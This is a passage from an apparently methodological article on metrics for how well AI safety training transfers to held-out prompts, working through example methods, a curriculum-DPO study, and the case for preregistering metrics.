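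A large gap can remain despite good transfer if the held-out test was harder to begin with. With the reasoning method of Wang and colleagues, the failure rate was 6 points higher on past-tense requests than on plain ones, compared with 20 points higher for the baseline. Training cut the failure rate by 15 points on past-tense requests but by only 1 point on plain ones, because the baseline failed on only 1% of plain requests.

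*Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) treats a large gap as a sign that the test data have shifted a lot, while *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* (2025) treats a small gap, computed by the same subtraction, as a sign that a training method is robust. By the identity, a trained model's gap includes both the difficulty of the shift and the loss of gain, so it can't measure either alone. A shifted test isn't always harder. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Kernel Regression* (2021) searched for and found test mixtures of handwritten digits on which a simple model had lower error than on data like its training data.

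A method can also lose gain because the baseline already does well on held-out cases. Here the baseline fails on only 20% of them, so no method can gain more than 20 points. Method A gained 36 points in distribution, so at least 16 of the 24 points it lost were unavoidable, and the other 8 are failures that remain after training. Method B lost 14 points, of which 4 were unavoidable and 10 are remaining failures. B lost less in total only because it had gained less in distribution.

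### Methods A and B side by side

The table shows the results for the two methods. For the transfer ratio and the performance gap recovered, we again assume a reference model that fails on 5% of held-out cases.

| Summary | Method A | Method B | Favors |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-distribution failure rate | 4% | 16% | A |
| Held-out failure rate | 8% | 10% | A |
| Held-out gain, points | 12 | 10 | A |
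| Held-out relative reduction | 60% | 50% | A |
| Held-out gain, log odds | 1.06 | 0.81 | A |
| Transfer ratio (lower is better) | 1.6 | 2.0 | A |
| Performance gap recovered | 80% | 67% | A |
| Raw generalization gap, points | +4 | −6 | B |
| Retained share, points | 33% | 42% | B |
| Retained share, relative reductions | 67% | 83% | B |
| Retained share, log odds | 38% | 65% | B |
| Effective robustness, points | −2.2 | +1.6 | B |

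Method B is less safe on both tests. Every summary that ranks it higher compares the held-out result with t_in, so a model can score better by failing on familiar prompts. Summaries that use only held-out results don't have this flaw, and when two methods share a baseline and a test, these summaries always rank them by t_out.

Young reports exact scores on both public and new prompts for nine guardrails, which makes 36 pairs. In 13 of those pairs, the guardrail with the larger gap between its two scores was more accurate on both sets. The two sets contain different mixes of prompts, so these pairs illustrate how the gap metric behaves but are not a good basis for choosing a guardrail.

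Image researchers found the same disagreement years earlier. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, tested classifiers on photographs with added noise, blur, snow and similar damage. Their first metric divides a classifier's errors on damaged images by those of AlexNet, an older network. ResNet-50, a newer one, scored 76.7%, so it made about a quarter fewer errors than AlexNet. Their second metric subtracts each network's errors on clean images before dividing. By that metric, robustness had barely changed between AlexNet and the ResNets, or had even declined. ResNet-50's error rate on clean images was only 23.9%, compared with 43.5% for AlexNet, so its errors had more room to rise when the images were damaged.

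### Curriculum learning on rare and common topics

In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) tested whether safety training works better when the examples run from easy to hard. They started with three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters whose built-in safeguards had been removed. The standard method, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains a model on pairs of safe and unsafe responses to the same prompt to make the safe one more likely relative to the unsafe one. In their version of DPO, Staged-Competence, a pair is easy if the model's own answer is already closer to the safe response. Training has three stages of increasing difficulty, and harder pairs are added gradually within each stage.

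They then grouped the test prompts by topic. Seven topics, including malware and fraud, each made up less than 5% of the training prompts. The next table treats these rare topics as the held-out shift and the common ones as the in-distribution test. The first two rows give the published failure rates, and the other rows are derived from them.

| | Rare topics | Common topics | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
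| Failure rate, standard DPO | 29.7% | 16.5% | Gap of 13.2 points |
| Failure rate, Staged-Competence | 7.5% | 4.4% | Gap of 3.1 points |
| Gain, points | 22.2 | 12.1 | Retained share 183% |
| Relative reduction | 75% | 73% | Retained share 102% |
| Gain, log odds | 1.65 | 1.46 | Retained share 113% |
| Gain, prompts per failure | 10.0 | 16.7 | Retained share 60% |

Kumar and colleagues' method, Staged-Competence, removed about three-quarters of the failures that remained with standard DPO, both on the topics with the least training data and on the common ones. They emphasize that it helped most on the rare topics, which did gain nearly twice as many points. But the rare topics also had more failures to remove. Models failed on them 1.8 times as often as on the common topics with standard DPO, and 1.7 times as often with Staged-Competence.

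The starting rates of 29.7% and 16.5% are what remained after standard DPO, so the 183% compares two kinds of safety training. Before any safety training, the models gave harmful responses to between 73% and 94% of the test prompts, depending on the model and the benchmark, with an average of 85%. The paper doesn't give these rates by topic. If the untrained rate was 85% for both rare and common topics, standard DPO's percentage-point reduction on rare topics was 81% of its reduction on common ones, and the figure for Staged-Competence was 96%. If the untrained rate was 80% on rare topics and 90% on common ones, the figures were 68% and 85%. Staged-Competence transfers better than standard DPO under either assumption, but both assumptions give figures far below 183%.

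The rare topics weren't held out. Together they made up 14% of the training prompts and 39% of the test prompts, so the comparison is between topics with little training data and topics with a lot. The common topics aren't a clean in-distribution test either, because all the test prompts came from three benchmarks separate from the training data. A simple classifier could tell training prompts from benchmark prompts almost perfectly.

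Kumar and colleagues ran an in-distribution test, which measured how often a model gives the safe response in a new pair a higher probability than the unsafe one. Averaged over the three models, this score rose from 86.2% to 88.0%, while the rate of harmful responses on the benchmarks fell by 13.6 points. Dividing the 13.6-point drop by the 1.8-point rise would give a retained share of more than 700%, but this ratio isn't meaningful because a preference between two written responses and a rate of harmful answers are different quantities.

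Effective robustness can't be calculated by topic, because it requires fitting a line to results from many methods, and only two methods have results for each topic. Scores for whole benchmarks suggest that the in-distribution test predicts benchmark results poorly. On Qwen3-8B, an earlier curriculum method called Curri-DPO scored 89.2% on that test and Staged-Competence scored 88.8%, but Curri-DPO gave harmful responses to about 34% of benchmark prompts on average, compared with 13% for Staged-Competence. Qwen accounts for about 60% of the improvement across the three models, so the pooled figures in the table mostly reflect Qwen's results.

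### Leaving out one category

The comparison between rare and common topics also depends on a single category. The topic labels cover eleven kinds of harm plus "Other / Not Clearly Harmful", which falls in the common group. This category accounts for 4.4% of the test prompts but more than half of the failures that remained in the common group after Staged-Competence. One could reasonably exclude it, since answering a prompt that isn't clearly harmful may not be a failure, or keep it, since the judge found the responses themselves harmful.

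Without that category, the failure rate on common topics fell from 13.8% to 2.3%. The share of the gain retained on rare topics drops from 113% to 85% in log odds and from 102% to 89% in relative reductions, so by those measures the gain now seems to shrink on rare topics. Measured in percentage points, the share rises from 183% to 192%.

Excluding the category also makes the gap between rare and common topics shrink when measured as a difference in failure rates but grow when measured as a ratio. The difference fell from 15.9 points with standard DPO to 5.2 with Staged-Competence, but models went from failing 2.1 times as often on rare topics as on common ones to failing 3.3 times as often.

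The difference between two rates can shrink while their ratio grows. Moonesinghe and Beckles (2015), in *Measuring health disparities*, give the example of infant deaths in the United States. Between 1950 and 1988, the difference between the Black and White rates fell from 17.1 to 9.1 deaths per 1,000 births, but the Black rate went from 64% higher than the White rate to 107% higher. They prove that the difference and the ratio can move in opposite directions only if both rates rise or both fall. When both fall, the ratio shrinks only if the higher rate falls by the larger proportion. Successful safety training usually lowers both failure rates, so the difference and the ratio can easily disagree about whether the gap has narrowed.

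### Which question does each metric answer?

Most of these disagreements disappear once each metric is matched with a question. The table does this for methods A and B.

| Question | Metric | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|---|
| How safe is the model under the shift? | Held-out failure rate | 8% | 10% |
| How far do familiar tests mislead? | Raw generalization gap | 4 points too optimistic | 6 points too pessimistic |
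| What did the training change there? | Held-out safety gain | 12 points | 10 points |
| Which method transfers more efficiently? | Retained share, points | 33% | 42% |

All four rows can be true at once. *Measuring Coverage in MNCH*, a paper on health services for mothers and children, similarly describes absolute and relative inequality as complementary rather than inconsistent.

A developer choosing a model to release needs the first row and the refusal rates on harmless requests. Neither the gap nor the retained share should override the first row. If A and B are the only candidates and refuse harmless requests equally often, A is the better choice for these conditions.

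The second row is for someone who has only familiar test results and wants to know how much to trust them. For this purpose, the size and direction of the gap between familiar and held-out scores matter more than the ranking. B has the larger gap, but its familiar score overestimates failures, which is the safer error. A company that planned for A's familiar failure rate of 4% would see twice as many failures as it expected.

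The third row measures a causal effect, so its value depends on the baseline. Kumar and colleagues' method gained 22.2 points on rare topics over standard DPO, and the effect of all the safety training must be much larger.

The fourth row is mainly useful to researchers who want to develop a method further. Suppose they trained B harder until its in-distribution gain matched A's 36 points. If B still kept 42% of its gain, it would gain 15 points on the held-out test and fail on 5% of cases, compared with A's 8%. But the share might not stay at 42%, especially as the held-out failure rate approached zero. A high retained share is a reason to run that experiment, which would show whether B does better than A.

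### Choosing a metric after seeing the results

Since the same results can give a retained share of 60% or 183%, researchers can pick the summary that suits them, perhaps without realizing it. The *Report from Dagstuhl Seminar 23031* (2023), from a meeting on experiments with search and recommendation systems, lists "selective, post hoc use of metrics to find positive results" among common flaws.

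Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, shows how freely researchers could select a result in a related setting. She tested whether an irrelevant number pulls language models' estimates toward it, using 2,430 combinations of model, prompt, question and analysis. Depending on the combination, the effect was strongly positive, absent or strongly negative. She argues that the danger of selection is greatest where researchers have many defensible choices and can try each one cheaply. Switching to a different summary of the same results is cheaper still, because it needs no new runs.

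Publishing all four failure rates lets any reader calculate the other metrics, but a headline metric may still sway readers who have the raw rates in front of them. *Impact of Selective Evidence Presentation on Judgments of Health Inequality Trends* (Harper, King and Young, 2013) describes an experiment that suggests this. Forty students saw the death rates in two groups before and after an imaginary health program, and about a third of their initial judgments were that inequality had increased. They then saw the same rates again with one extra graph, which showed either the difference between the groups or the ratio. When the difference had shrunk and the ratio had grown, 70% of judgments in the ratio group were that inequality had increased, compared with 25% in the difference group. When the two measures agreed, the choice of graph did not affect judgments. The sample was small and the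 diseases were fictional.

For that reason, researchers should also name their main metric before they see the results. The *CONSORT 2025 statement*, by Hopewell, Chan and colleagues (2025), covers both safeguards in its checklist for reports of randomized trials in medicine. Reports should include outcomes specified in advance, along with how the researchers planned to analyze and aggregate them. For yes-or-no outcomes, reports should give each group's result and both absolute and relative effects.

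But a checklist doesn't ensure that people follow it. According to *Protocol for a review of statistical methods used to estimate risk ratios*, past reviews found that only 8% to 20% of trials reported both kinds of effect. Reporting may be worse in abstracts. *Why clinical trial outcomes fail to translate into benefits for patients* describes a review of health inequalities research in which 88% of the abstracts that gave an effect measure gave only a relative one, and 2% gave both.

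AI research has weaker rules. *Reproducibility* (2025) notes that AI publication venues don't require preregistration, which means publicly committing to a plan before collecting data. Some newer standards encourage it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), which covers tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities, gives full credit only to reports that state whether the developers registered in advance how they would interpret the results. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) ask whether an evaluation's designers published their plan before building the evaluation.

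Preregistration works only if developers choose the metric before they see any held-out results. A developer who has already run the held-out tests a dozen times during development knows roughly which metric will make the results look best. Vaccaro therefore asks researchers to disclose their pilot tests too. Preregistration also doesn't fix a poor choice of metric, such as using the raw gap as a criterion for release.
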